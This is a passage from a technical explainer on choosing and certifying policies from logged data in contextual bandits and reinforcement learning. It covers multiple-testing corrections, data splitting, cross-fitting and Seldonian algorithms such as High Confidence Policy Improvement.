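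The margin of the chosen policy doesn't appear in the result. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves a similar result for measures of risk as well as average reward: the possible loss depends only on how accurately the data measure the best policy, however poorly they measure the others. Choosing the highest estimate gives a weaker guarantee. The same steps then show only that

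V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − m(π) − m(π̂),

and m(π̂) may be very large, because noisy candidates tend to have the highest estimates.

In the earlier example, the 50 candidates close to the behaviour policy have a true value of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.01, and the 50 more distant ones have a true value of 0.47 and a standard error of 0.04. With the Bonferroni correction, the margins are 0.033 and 0.132. Pessimism, which chooses the policy with the highest lower bound, guarantees a policy within 0.066 of the best, while choosing the highest estimate only guarantees one within 0.165. The highest lower bound averages about 0.490 in the first group and 0.428 in the second, so the organisation will almost always choose from the first group. Even this bound will usually be below 0.50, so the organisation will usually keep its current policy.

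The guarantee is useful only if the log covers a good candidate well. When K = 100, a policy worth 0.60 with a standard error of 0.05 has an average corrected bound of 0.435. It would usually rank below a policy worth 0.52 with a standard error of 0.005, whose bound averages 0.504. Pessimism protects the organisation against a bad choice, but it also misses some good policies that the log covers poorly.

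Kuzborskij and colleagues tested this strategy in 2021 on contextual bandits made from classification problems. In each context, the correct action earned a reward of 1 and the others earned 0. The behaviour policy systematically got two actions wrong. The three candidates were a nearly perfect policy built for the test and two policies trained on logged data. Each method scored the candidates and chose the one with the highest score. Bounds with a finite-sample guarantee used δ/3 for each candidate.

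On simulated data, choosing by the new lower bound selected the best policy in every trial, with an average reward of 1.00. Choosing by the doubly robust estimate alone gave average rewards of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.95 with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 records. On all eight real datasets, the new bound gave average rewards of 0.90 or 0.91, while those from the doubly robust estimate ranged from 0.21 to 0.91. This is good evidence that noise in the estimates can lead to a bad choice even among three policies. However, one candidate was far better than it would be in most applications, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find small improvements among many similar policies.

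Some lower bounds did badly too. One, based on empirical likelihood, is valid only as the number of records goes to infinity. In a simulation with 10,000 records and an effective sample size of 655, it was close to the true value on average but varied so much that, for small δ, it exceeded the true value more often than δ allows. On the real datasets, choosing policies by this bound gave average rewards between 0.21 and 0.71. Another bound, based on Chebyshev's inequality, was so loose that it couldn't select any policy on seven of the eight datasets. The new bound never exceeded the true value in 100 repetitions of the simulation, so it was also looser than necessary.

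The original proof of the new bound contained a mistake. Kuzborskij and colleagues later corrected it, but the corrected proof applies only when exactly one action in each context has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. Classification meets this condition, but advertising, for example, does not, because a visitor might click on several advertisements or none. The correction also loosened the bound, usually by a few per cent. But on the smallest dataset, with 1,484 records, a factor that multiplies one candidate's estimate in the bound fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

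Later papers have looked for tighter bounds to use in the same way. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) uses a logarithm to dampen large weights. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) uses a betting argument that doesn't need an upper limit on the weights. For each possible value of the policy, the analyst imagines a gambler who bets on the weighted rewards at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. The analyst rules out the value if the gambler would have become improbably rich.

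### Using the correlation between candidates

The Bonferroni correction is nearly exact when the errors are independent. With 100 independent candidates that each have a true value of 0.50, the chance of a false approval is 4.9%, just below the permitted 5%. When the candidates are similar, their bounds tend to fail together. The union bound then counts the same failures many times, which makes the correction stricter than necessary. In the case study with 2,949 policies, Cho and colleagues found no errors with the Bonferroni correction, although the permitted rate was 10%. This may be partly because many of the policies really were safe.

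A sup-t band replaces the union bound with a simulation of how the errors vary together. Cho and colleagues use it in both papers.

1. For each record, the analyst computes its contribution to each candidate's estimate. The averages of these contributions are the estimates, and their covariances show which estimates tend to be too high together.
2. The analyst simulates many sets of K normal errors with mean zero and the same covariances. *CSPI-MT* uses 10,000 sets.
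3. In each set, the analyst divides every error by its standard error and records the largest result.
4. The multiplier is the number that 95% of these largest results don't exceed, if δ = 0.05.
5. The lower bound for each candidate is its estimate minus this multiplier times its standard error.

All the bounds hold at once exactly when the largest standardised error is no higher than the multiplier, and the simulation sets the multiplier so that this happens 95% of the time. For 100 candidates with the same correlation between every pair, the multipliers are:

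| Correlation | Bonferroni multiplier | Sup-t multiplier | Chance that a candidate worth 0.55 passes with sup-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.29 | 3.28 | 21–22% |
| 0.5 | 3.29 | 3.05 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 3.29 | 2.37 | 55% |

Policies with neighbouring thresholds often have correlations this high. Cho and colleagues estimate each policy's improvement over the baseline directly, so records where a policy and the baseline agree contribute nothing to the estimate. This removes noise that would otherwise hide a small difference.

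The sup-t band relies on a joint normal approximation for all the estimates and on covariances estimated from the data, so its coverage is not guaranteed at any finite sample size. If a few records have very large weights, the estimated covariances may be badly wrong, and an empirical Bernstein bound with a union bound is safer.

### Testing candidates in order

Other corrections make better use of the allowed error probability by testing the candidates one after another, using their p-values. A candidate's p-value is the smallest error probability at which it would pass the test, so a candidate tested alone passes if its p-value is at most δ. In the running example, an estimate of 0.54 is two standard errors above 0.50 and has a p-value of 0.023.

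Holm's procedure starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with δ/K. If that candidate passes, the procedure compares the next smallest with δ/(K − 1), then the next with δ/(K − 2), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose four candidates have estimates of 0.552, 0.546, 0.541 and 0.520, with p-values of 0.005, 0.011, 0.020 and 0.159. The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.0125, so two candidates pass. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so three pass.

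To see why the chance of any false approval is at most δ, suppose that K₀ of the K candidates are no better than the current policy. Before the first false approval, the procedure can have approved at most the K − K₀ good candidates, so its threshold is at most δ/K₀. A false approval can therefore happen only if at least one of the K₀ bad candidates has a p-value of δ/K₀ or less. By the union bound, the chance of this is at most K₀ · δ/K₀ = δ.

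Holm's procedure approves every candidate that the Bonferroni correction approves, and sometimes more. But its first threshold is also δ/K, so it approves nothing when the Bonferroni correction approves nothing. It helps an organisation that wants several approved policies to choose from, perhaps so it can deploy the cheapest, but doesn't help an organisation that needs only one policy to pass.

Fixed-sequence testing can help with that first approval. Before looking at the evaluation data, the organisation ranks the candidates from most to least promising. It tests each in turn at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve a bad candidate only if it approves the first bad one in the order. That candidate was fixed in advance and passes with probability at most δ, so the chance of any false approval is also at most δ, however long the list is.

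With this method, a first candidate worth 0.55 has an 80% chance of passing, even if 99 more follow it. The drawback is that the results depend heavily on the order. If the first candidate is worth only 0.50, the procedure stops there 95% of the time and never tests the better ones. Even if the first five are all worth 0.55 and have independent errors, all five pass only about 33% of the time.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) applies these methods to choosing the settings of a trained model. For each setting, it computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the model's error rate or other risk is above an acceptable level. A procedure such as Bonferroni or fixed-sequence testing then uses the p-values to produce a list of settings, and with probability at least 1 − δ every setting on the list is acceptable. The user may pick any of them, even by comparing their performance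 on the same data. The method also works for policies if the hypothesis is that a candidate is no better than the current policy.

In their experiments, fixed-sequence testing had much more power than the Bonferroni correction on problems with a natural order. When the best starting point is unclear, they suggest using several and dividing δ among them. With five starting points, each test has an error probability of 0.01, and a candidate worth 0.55 at one of those points has a 57% chance of passing. They also describe a graphical method in which each candidate starts with a share of δ, which is transferred to its neighbours if the candidate is approved. For example, approving a threshold of 60 could make it easier for thresholds of 59 and 61 to pass.

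Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) review the methods that grew out of this work in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*. Pareto testing handles several objectives, such as reward and cost. It uses separate data to find the candidates that no other candidate beats on every objective, puts them in order, and applies fixed-sequence testing. A 2025 extension replaces the single order with a graph based on the organisation's prior knowledge of which candidates are likely to be reliable. Another variant collects evaluation data in stages and concentrates on promising candidates, which isn't possible with a fixed log.

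One of Farzaneh and Simeone's examples is a policy that shares radio capacity among mobile users. They required an average delay of at most 10 milliseconds, with δ = 0.20, and compared 256 settings on 100 random splits of the data. The setting with the lowest measured delay broke the limit on fresh data in 66% of the runs. No run broke the limit when they used Hoeffding's inequality with the Bonferroni correction. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the correction, because the uncorrected method always deployed its top-ranked setting without testing whether it met the limit.

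Other procedures control the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of approved candidates that are bad. These procedures approve more candidates, but their guarantee is weaker for an organisation that will deploy only one. A list that is 95% good on average can still contain a bad policy, and that policy may have the highest estimate.

### Which candidates count towards K

K must include every candidate that the analyst scored on the evaluation data, even those discarded immediately. Suppose that an analyst scores 100 policies, each worth 0.50, drops the 95 with the lowest estimates, and applies the Bonferroni correction to the remaining five. The margin is then 0.047, and the winner's bound averages about 0.550 − 0.047 = 0.503, so the winner again looks like an improvement when it isn't. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false approval is 63%. The correction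 should use K = 100, because any of the 100 policies could have made the final five with a lucky enough estimate.

K includes random seeds, checkpoints and abandoned versions of a policy, as well as different outcomes and subgroups if the analyst would have reported a success on any of them. If the exact count is lost, it is safer to overestimate K, because doubling it from 100 to 200 raises the margin only from 0.066 to 0.070, while using 5 when the true count is 100 makes the bound invalid.

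K doesn't include policies that the organisation rejected for reasons unrelated to the evaluation data, such as high cost or poor results on other records. In *SNPL*, Cho and colleagues used most of their roughly 1.2 million observations to construct the 2,949 policies. They tested the policies only on the remaining 13,000 or so observations, which meant that policies discarded during construction didn't add to K. They could not have used the construction data for the tests, because those data had already shaped the policies.

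Counting the policies is harder when a search program uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, because the list of candidates then depends on the evaluation data. A union bound must cover every policy the program might have tried if the scores had been different, not just the ones it did try. That number can be enormous, and it is infinite if a setting such as a risk threshold can take any value. The Bonferroni correction then gives no usable bound, and the analyst needs either fresh data or another way to measure how much freedom the search had.

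## What does keeping data aside for evaluation gain and cost?

Data splitting removes the need to count candidates. The analyst randomly divides the log into selection data and evaluation data, uses any method to arrive at one policy from the selection data, and then scores only that policy on the evaluation data. A search program can try a million settings on the selection data without making the final test less valid.

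### Why splitting works

Let D₁ be the selection data, D₂ the evaluation data and π̂ the policy chosen using D₁. The records are independent of each other, so knowing D₁ reveals nothing about the luck in D₂. Once D₁ is known, π̂ is one particular policy, just as if someone had named it before collecting D₂. Everything that holds for a policy fixed in advance therefore holds here:

E[V̂₂(π̂) | D₁] = V(π̂) and P(L₂(π̂) > V(π̂) | D₁) ≤ δ,

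where V̂₂ and L₂ are the importance-weighted estimate and the ordinary lower bound computed from D₂. The second statement is true for every possible D₁, so the overall error probability is also at most δ. The number of candidates doesn't appear anywhere.

Suppose the organisation in the running example has 100 candidates, all worth 0.50, and uses half of its 10,000 records for selection and half for evaluation. The standard error on each half is 0.02 × √2 = 0.028. The winner's estimate on the selection data averages 0.571, which is more inflated than when all the records are used for selection. But its estimate on the evaluation data averages 0.500. Its lower bound on the evaluation data averages 0.453 and exceeds 0.50 only 5% of the time. Splitting therefore corrects both the estimate and the bound, while the Bonferroni correction corrects only the bound.

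The organisation can also test a short list of policies on the evaluation data, as long as it corrects for the number of policies on the list. Fafchamps and Labonne (2016), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference about Causal Effects*, calculated the chance of a false finding when a researcher tests 100 hypotheses and only one effect is real. If the researcher tests them all once at the 5% level, a false finding is almost certain. If the researcher tests them on half the data and retests only the significant ones on the other half, the chance drops to 21.9%. A Bonferroni correction for the number of retested hypotheses lowers it to below 5%.

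The argument holds only if the estimate is unbiased for a fixed policy. A model-based estimate can be just as wrong on held-out data as on the original data.

### What to split, and how information leaks

The analyst has to split whole trajectories, not single steps. If some of a patient's days go into the selection data and the rest into the evaluation data, a patient who recovers unusually well will make the same policies look better than they are in both. All of a patient's hospital stays should also go in the same part. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) splits by trajectory in its experiments. In two of its environments, the data contain 2,030 steps but only 35 trajectories, which it divides into 18 and 17.

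Splitting fails if the evaluation data still influence which policy is chosen. For example, an analyst who has to estimate the behaviour probabilities might fit a behaviour model to all the records before splitting them. If the analyst then uses that model to train or rank the candidates, the chosen policy depends on the evaluation data.

A very flexible behaviour model can also distort the evaluation. In the extreme case, it memorises the action in each record and gives that action a probability close to 1. For the two-action log and the candidate that takes B 60% of the time, the weights should be 0.5 for A and 3 for B, but they become 0.4 and 0.6, and the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.23. Fitting the model on the selection data alone prevents it from memorising the evaluation records, although it may still be inaccurate.

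Evaluation data can also leak into the choice of policy. If the chosen policy fails its test, the organisation will be tempted to pick another and try it on the same data. This is multiple testing again. With five policies worth 0.50 and independent errors, the chance of a false approval is 23%. The University of Cambridge's teaching note *Dataset splitting* points out that the problem doesn't arise if researchers use the test set only once. An organisation that wants up to five attempts can set that limit beforehand and apply a Bonferroni correction.

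Analysts who intend to use the evaluation data only once may still look at it again. To prevent this, Fafchamps and Labonne propose that economists send their data to a third party, who splits the data at random, scrambles the identifiers and returns only one part. The economists get the other part after a journal has accepted their paper and its methods. A company could do something similar by giving the evaluation data to a separate team.

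### The two costs

Splitting makes the final estimate less precise. If the evaluation data are a fraction f of the log, the margin of the lower bound becomes

1.645 × SE / √f,

where SE is the standard error on the full log. In the running example, the margin grows from 0.033 to 0.047 when f is one half, and to 0.074 when f is one fifth.

Splitting also makes the choice worse, because only a fraction 1 − f of the records is left to make it. The earlier formula for the expected regret with two candidates becomes

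d · Φ(−d√(1 − f) / s),

where d is still the gap between their true values and s the standard error of the difference between their estimates on the full log. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.02, the chance of picking the worse candidate rises from 24% to 31% if the organisation chooses on half the records, and to 38% if it chooses on a fifth. If the selection data are also used to train the policies, the candidates themselves will tend to be worse too.

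A larger f reduces the first cost and increases the second. In 1975 the statistician David Cox worked out the combined effect for a simple case, which Vovk (2020), in *A note on data splitting with e-values*, reproduces. A slightly more general version has K candidates with independent errors. The best one is better than the current policy by D, and the others are all worse than the best one by d. The probability that the organisation chooses the best candidate and that it passes is

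Φ(D√f / SE − 1.645) × ∫ Φ(v)^(K−1) φ(v − d√(1 − f) / SE) dv.

The first factor is the chance of passing and the second is the chance of being chosen. They multiply because the two parts of the log are independent. The table applies the formula to ten candidates, the best of which has a value of 0.58. In the first column of results, all ten are equally good, so any choice counts as correct.

| Fraction f kept for evaluation | Other nine worth 0.58 | Other nine worth 0.50 | Other nine worth 0.42 |
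|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 98% | 42% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 97% | 59% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 76% | 93% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 74% | 81% |

When the candidates are equally good, the choice doesn't matter, so nearly all the records should go to evaluation. When the best candidate is far ahead, a small amount of selection data is enough to find it. The organisation needs the most selection data when the differences between candidates are large enough to matter but hard to detect.

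An organisation rarely knows the gaps in advance. Evaluating on 60% of the records is a reasonable compromise in this example because the result is never more than five percentage points below the best in the table. Fafchamps and Labonne found that, in their setting with 100 hypotheses, a 50/50 split was more likely to detect the real effect than a 30/70 or 70/30 split at every sample size they tried.

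Splitting the data reduces power even when the fraction is well chosen. In Cox's calculations for ten candidates and δ = 0.01, a best candidate four standard errors ahead of the rest was chosen and passed the test 64% of the time when f was 0.6. An exact test that used all the data and corrected for the ten comparisons succeeded 82% of the time. That test is possible only because the ten candidates are known in advance.

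### Different splits, different answers

Cox also pointed out that two people who analyse the same data by the same method can get different answers because they split the data differently. Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, measured how much this matters in published economic research. One study estimated how information about prospective jobs affected the employment of 890 trainees in India. Ritzwoller and Romano repeated its analysis with many random splits, each dividing the data into five parts. The middle 90% of the estimates ranged from 0.094 to 0.131, a width equal to 68% of the typical standard error. Whether the effect was statistically significant depended on the split. In a simplified analysis of a cash transfer programme in Kenya, the range was 190% of the standard error.

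This variation also lets an analyst cheat by drawing new splits until the preferred policy passes, which is another form of multiple testing. Fixing the split before the analysis prevents this, but the result still depends on one random draw.

Averaging over many splits makes the result more stable. Ritzwoller and Romano give a rule for deciding when to stop. The analyst chooses a tolerance ξ and a probability β, and keeps adding splits until the estimated variance of the average, treating the data as fixed, is at most

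½ · (ξ / z)²,

where z is the normal multiplier for a two-sided error of β, such as 1.96 for 5%. Two analysts who follow this rule on the same data will then get averages that differ by more than ξ with a probability of about β, provided that ξ is small. If results from single splits have a standard deviation of 0.02, getting within 0.005 of each other 95% of the time takes about 123 splits.

A stable average may not be a valid test, because the splits reuse the same records and their results are correlated. Vovk notes that an average of p-values has to be doubled to be a valid p-value, so the average must be at most 0.025 for a test at the 5% level. He suggests using e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true, in which case it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. The average of several e-values is also an e-value,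 however strongly they are correlated, so an analyst can average over any number of splits chosen in advance without a further correction.

When the splits choose different policies, these averages can show that at least one candidate is better than the current policy, but not which one.

### Repeated splits for choosing a learning algorithm

Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, chose an algorithm and its hyperparameters by repeatedly splitting the trajectories in half at random. For each split, they trained one policy per combination of algorithm and hyperparameters on one half and scored it on the other. They then used the combination with the highest average score to train a final policy on all the data.

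They give an example of how a single split can fail. Only one of 64 equally likely trajectories earns a high return, so a log of 200 contains about three high-return trajectories. The best algorithm needs at least one in the training half to learn the right policy and at least one in the evaluation half to score well. When the log contains three, the split puts them all in the same half 24.6% of the time, and the analyst then picks the wrong algorithm. Averaging over many splits avoids this mistake.

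The experiments compared this method with cross-validation, which divides the data into equal parts, called folds, and uses each fold once for scoring and the rest for training. The table shows the true average return of the final policy in four simulated tasks. All the methods retrained on the full data.

| Task | Two-fold cross-validation | Five-fold cross-validation | Two random splits | Five random splits | Best available |
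|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment, 1,000 patients | 0.74 | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Sepsis treatment (simpler version), 200 patients | −10.26 | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
| Two robot arms moving an object, 200 demonstrations | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Tutoring, 200 students | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.43 |

Five random splits did best in all four tasks. In the sepsis task with 1,000 patients, where the search covered 540 combinations, a single split did worst of all the methods compared. Nie and colleagues explain that two-fold cross-validation repeats the training and scoring too few times, while five-fold cross-validation leaves too few trajectories for scoring. The advantage of five splits shrank as the data grew, and with 5,000 patients a single split did almost as well.

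Using more splits can't make up for a poor estimator. In the sepsis task with 1,000 patients, Nie and colleagues also tried eight versions of a model-based estimate whose assumptions didn't fit the task. The resulting policies had true returns between −75.54 and 2.84, compared with 6.75 when they used importance weighting that divides by the sum of the weights.

The paper also acknowledges that its method doesn't accurately estimate the final policy's value, because that policy is trained on all the data. The method helps an organisation choose well, but an organisation that needs a lower confidence bound on the policy's value must still keep some data aside.

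Later work has adopted the same idea. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) compares its method, which chooses policies for different subgroups of people, with a baseline that uses repeated random sampling, averaged over 20 repetitions. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* chooses a setting of its estimator by dividing the trajectories into three folds with separate roles. In one experiment it averages the scores over all six assignments of folds to roles.

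### What cross-validation and cross-fitting measure

Cross-fitting splits the data into folds as cross-validation does, but uses them to estimate a quantity, such as a policy's value, rather than to choose a model. With two folds, the analyst learns policy π̂₁ from the first half and evaluates it on the second, then learns π̂₂ from the second half and evaluates it on the first. The analyst averages the two estimates, so every record contributes to the evaluation.

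Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, calculated how much precision this recovers in large samples. A single split multiplies the variance by 1/f, while M independent random splits multiply it by

(1/f + M − 1) / M.

When f is one half, this factor is 2 for one split, 1.2 for five and 1.1 for ten. Cross-fitting reduces it to 1, the same as evaluating on the full log. Using more folds also leaves more data for training. With ten folds, each policy trains on 90% of the records.

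The drawback is that the average describes several policies. Two-fold cross-fitting estimates

½ V(π̂₁) + ½ V(π̂₂),

but the organisation will probably deploy a third policy, trained on all the data. Suppose that five-fold cross-fitting produces four policies worth 0.56 and one worth 0.40. Their average value is 0.528, which is the value of none of them, and the policy trained on all the data could resemble either kind. Jia, Imai and Li (2024), in *The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation*, make the same distinction: cross-validation assesses a learning algorithm's average performance over many possible training sets, and their own method aims to evaluate the one rule that was actually learned.

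An organisation can close this gap by deploying the mixture, picking one of the five policies at random for each decision, or for each trajectory when decisions come in sequences. The value of this mixed policy is exactly the average that cross-fitting estimates. Fava describes a similar randomised rule for predictions. The disadvantage is that some patients or customers will get the bad policy.

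Fava's result for the confidence interval requires the learned model to converge as the data grow, though it can do so at any speed and need not converge to the best model. This condition can fail when two quite different policies are nearly tied, because the choice may keep switching between them. Fava also shows that the usual normal interval can be too narrow when comparing two learned models, and develops a separate method for that case.

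Cross-validation doesn't remove the winner's curse. An analyst who cross-validates 100 learning algorithms and picks the one with the highest score still needs a separate set of records, not used in the comparison, to get an unbiased estimate of its performance.

### Using cross-validation to choose an estimator

Cross-validation can also help an analyst choose how to estimate the value of one fixed policy. Importance weighting, a reward model and a doubly robust method can give very different answers. Liu, Thomas and Brunskill, in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, tried an early version of this idea on a small problem with three possible models, only one of them correct. Cross-validation led to smaller errors than picking the model with the lowest estimated error, but larger errors than always using the correct model.

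*Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2025) develops a more complete method. Because the policy's true value is unknown, the method compares the estimates with an unbiased but noisy estimate of it.

1. The analyst randomly splits the log into two parts.
2. The analyst applies the estimator under consideration to one part, and an unbiased estimator, called the validator, to the other.
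3. The squared difference between the two results is the estimator's loss for that split.
4. The analyst repeats this for ten splits and adds a penalty to the average loss if the losses vary a lot.
5. The estimator with the lowest total is then applied to the full log.

Whichever is noisier, the estimator or the validator, gets more of the data. If the estimator's variance per record is σ₁² and the validator's is σ₂², the estimator gets a fraction σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²) of the records. A standard 90/10 split did much worse, because a validator that uses only a tenth of the data is often too noisy to be useful. Going from 10 splits to 100 helped only slightly, since all the splits draw on the same records.

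Cief and colleagues tested the method on contextual bandits made from nine classification datasets, with 500 runs for the main comparison. It consistently avoided the worst of the three estimators and was more accurate on average than two earlier selection methods. They also used it to tune the hyperparameters of seven other estimators under 90 conditions. Where theory recommended settings, those generally did best, but cross-validation often matched them, and it also works for estimators without such recommendations.

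The validator has to be unbiased. When Cief and colleagues used a reward model as the validator, the procedure chose the reward model as the estimator because both had the same bias, even though that estimator performed poorly.

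## How do Seldonian algorithms decide whether a policy is safe to return?

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data into two parts. It searches for a policy on one part, tests that policy once on the other, and returns it only if it passes. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found, and the organisation keeps its current policy. According to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Philip Thomas, a computer scientist there, and his colleagues named these algorithms after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

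### The requirement

The user describes unacceptable behaviour with a function g(π), which is above zero if policy π behaves unacceptably and at or below zero otherwise. In the running example, g(π) = 0.50 − V(π), so any policy worse than the current one has a positive g. Let a(D) be whatever algorithm a returns for the log D. A tutorial, UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, states the requirement for each constraint gᵢ as

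P(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ.

The probability is taken over repetitions of the whole data collection. Returning No Solution Found always counts as acceptable, so an algorithm that never returns a policy meets the requirement. A useful algorithm must also return good policies often.

Because refusals count as successes, the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. It limits how often a run returns a bad policy, but not the share of returned policies that are bad. Suppose an organisation runs such an algorithm on many problems and tests each candidate on 8,000 of 10,000 records. In 90% of the problems, the candidate is very slightly worse than the current policy and passes about 5% of the time. In the other 10%, the candidate is worth 0.55 and passes 72% of the time. Only 4.5% of all runs return a worse policy, which satisfies the guarantee. But fewer than 12% of runs return any policy at all, so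 about 38% of the returned policies are worse than the current ones.

A user can set several constraints, and the algorithm returns a policy only if it passes a test for each one. Suppose a candidate violates the second constraint. The algorithm can return it only if the test for that constraint wrongly passes it, which happens with probability at most δ₂, whatever the results of the other tests. If every δᵢ is 0.05, the chance of returning a policy that violates any constraint is at most 0.05, without a Bonferroni correction. Testing many candidates does require a correction, because a single pass is then enough for an approval. Requiring a pass on every constraint also makes the algorithm refuse more often. A policy with an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests passes all three only 51% of the time.

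### One candidate and one test

High Confidence Policy Improvement, which Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, already worked this way. The user supplies a log of trajectories, the lowest acceptable value and δ. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. It puts a fifth of the trajectories in a selection set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches for a single candidate policy, using only the selection set.
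3. It computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value from the test set.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is at least the lowest acceptable value, and No Solution Found otherwise.

As with other forms of data splitting, the bound needs no correction for the size of the search. In the running example, the test set has 8,000 records, which gives a standard error of 0.022 and a margin of 0.037, so a candidate needs an estimate of at least 0.537 to pass. A policy with a true value of 0.55 passes 72% of the time, compared with 80% if someone had named it in advance and tested it on all 10,000 records.

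### Searching for a policy that will pass

The policy with the highest estimate on the selection set is often a poor candidate. It may be far from the behaviour policy, in which case its margin will be wide and it will probably fail. The search therefore predicts the test result for every policy it considers. With a normal approximation, the predicted bound at δ = 0.05 is

V̂₁(π) − 1.645 · s₁ / √m,

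where V̂₁(π) is the estimate on the selection set, s₁ is the standard deviation of the weighted returns there, and m is the number of trajectories in the test set. If the predicted bounds of some policies are high enough to pass, the search picks the one among them with the highest estimated value. If none are, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound.

This prediction treats V̂₁(π) as the true value, and the search favours policies for which V̂₁(π) is too high. Suppose the search compares 100 policies, each with a true value of 0.50, and their estimates have independent errors. On 2,000 records the standard error is 0.045, so the highest estimate averages 0.612. Subtracting the margin of 0.037 gives a predicted bound of 0.575, which suggests that the policy will pass comfortably, but its actual chance of passing is 5%. The test still protects the organisation from a bad policy,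 but the search may have missed a better candidate.

Thomas and colleagues found that this overfitting was worst with few trajectories. Their remedy limits how far the candidate can move from an initial policy π₀, such as the current one. The search considers only mixtures of the form

α · π(a|x) + (1 − α) · π₀(a|x).

If π₀ takes an action 40% of the time and α is 0.5, the mixture must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. Mixing also limits the weights of long trajectories. If π₀ collected the log and takes a certain action half the time, while π always takes it, a ten-step trajectory can have a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 under π. With α = 0.5, the mixture takes the action 75% of the time, and the largest weight is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

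A small α prevents most overfitting but also rules out large improvements. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation within the selection set. For each value of α, it searches for the best mixture on all but one fold and scores the result on the remaining fold. It then runs a final search on the whole selection set, using the α with the highest average score. None of these steps use the test set, so the test remains valid.

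The UMass Amherst tutorial doubles the margin when predicting the test result, a simpler remedy that it calls "a hack". In the example with 100 equally good policies, this lowers the predicted bound from 0.575 to 0.539, so the predicted result would still be a pass. No fixed multiple of this margin can be right in general, because the margin depends on the size of the test set, while the overestimate depends on the size of the selection set and on how many policies the search compares.

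### Three bounds for the test

Thomas and colleagues tried three lower confidence bounds. The first two, described earlier, are a concentration inequality that caps large weighted returns and Student's t-test, which relies on a normal approximation. The third is the bootstrap, which imitates repeated data collection by resampling the existing data. The algorithm draws 2,000 samples with replacement, averages each, and takes the bound from the lower end of those averages after correcting for bias and skew.

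The earlier simulation with a skewed distribution, where the permitted error rate was 5%, also included the bootstrap.

| Bound | Guarantee | Error rate in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | Exact at any sample size | 0% |
| Student's t-test | Approximate | Below 5% in small samples, approaching 5% in large ones |
| Bootstrap | Approximate | About 5% at every sample size |

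The t-test is conservative here because the returns have a long upper tail. Most small samples contain none of the rare large returns, so their averages are too low. When a large return does appear, it raises the standard deviation as well as the average, which widens the margin. The bootstrap adjusts for the skew and so uses the data more efficiently, but both bounds are approximate, and for other distributions either can fail with probability greater than δ.

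Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm "safe" when it uses the concentration inequality and "semi-safe" when it uses either of the other two bounds. Even the exact guarantee assumes that the environment will behave after deployment as it did in the log. They point out that changes in the environment over time may cause more error than the normal approximation does.

### The 2015 experiments

One test problem was mountain car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The lowest acceptable value was an estimate of the initial policy's value, and δ was 0.05. With 50 trajectories, the version using the concentration inequality never changed the policy. With 900, it produced improvements, and mixing with cross-validation reduced the number needed to 400. The t-test version needed less data than the concentration inequality version, and the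 bootstrap version needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions found an optimal policy.

Another problem was choosing which advertisements to show to visitors, based on data from a Fortune 20 company. A repeated version of the algorithm found improvements on this problem within about 3,000 episodes, even with the concentration inequality. Conservative policy iteration, an older method with a theoretical guarantee, would have needed more than 1,400 trajectories to make a single change on a four-by-four grid. The new algorithms made large improvements on that grid with less data.

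These results showed that such guarantees could be practical for problems of this size. The algorithm made no errors on the grid or the advertising problem, and its error rate on mountain car was below 0.6%. However, the advertising results came from only ten runs, too few to check a 5% error rate closely.

### After a failed test

A Seldonian algorithm can return No Solution Found even when the candidate is good. In the running example, a policy worth 0.55 fails the safety test 28% of the time. The organisation can collect more data and try again, but every further test is another chance to approve a bad policy.

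Thomas and colleagues proposed a procedure called DAEDALUS for organisations that keep collecting data. It maintains a list of approved policies, which at first contains only the initial one, and repeats three steps:

1. It runs the approved policy with the highest estimated value for a set number of trajectories, adding a fifth of them to the selection set and the rest to the test set.
2. It uses High Confidence Policy Improvement to propose and test a new candidate.
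3. If the candidate passes and has a higher estimated value than every policy on the list, the procedure adds it to the list and empties the test set.

After a failure, the procedure keeps the test set and adds to it. This doesn't invalidate the next test, because the next candidate still comes only from the selection set. But if the procedure kept the old test data after adding a new policy to the list, it would test later candidates on data that had helped to shape them. The old data helped decide that the new policy would run, and the trajectories that policy produces will influence later candidates.

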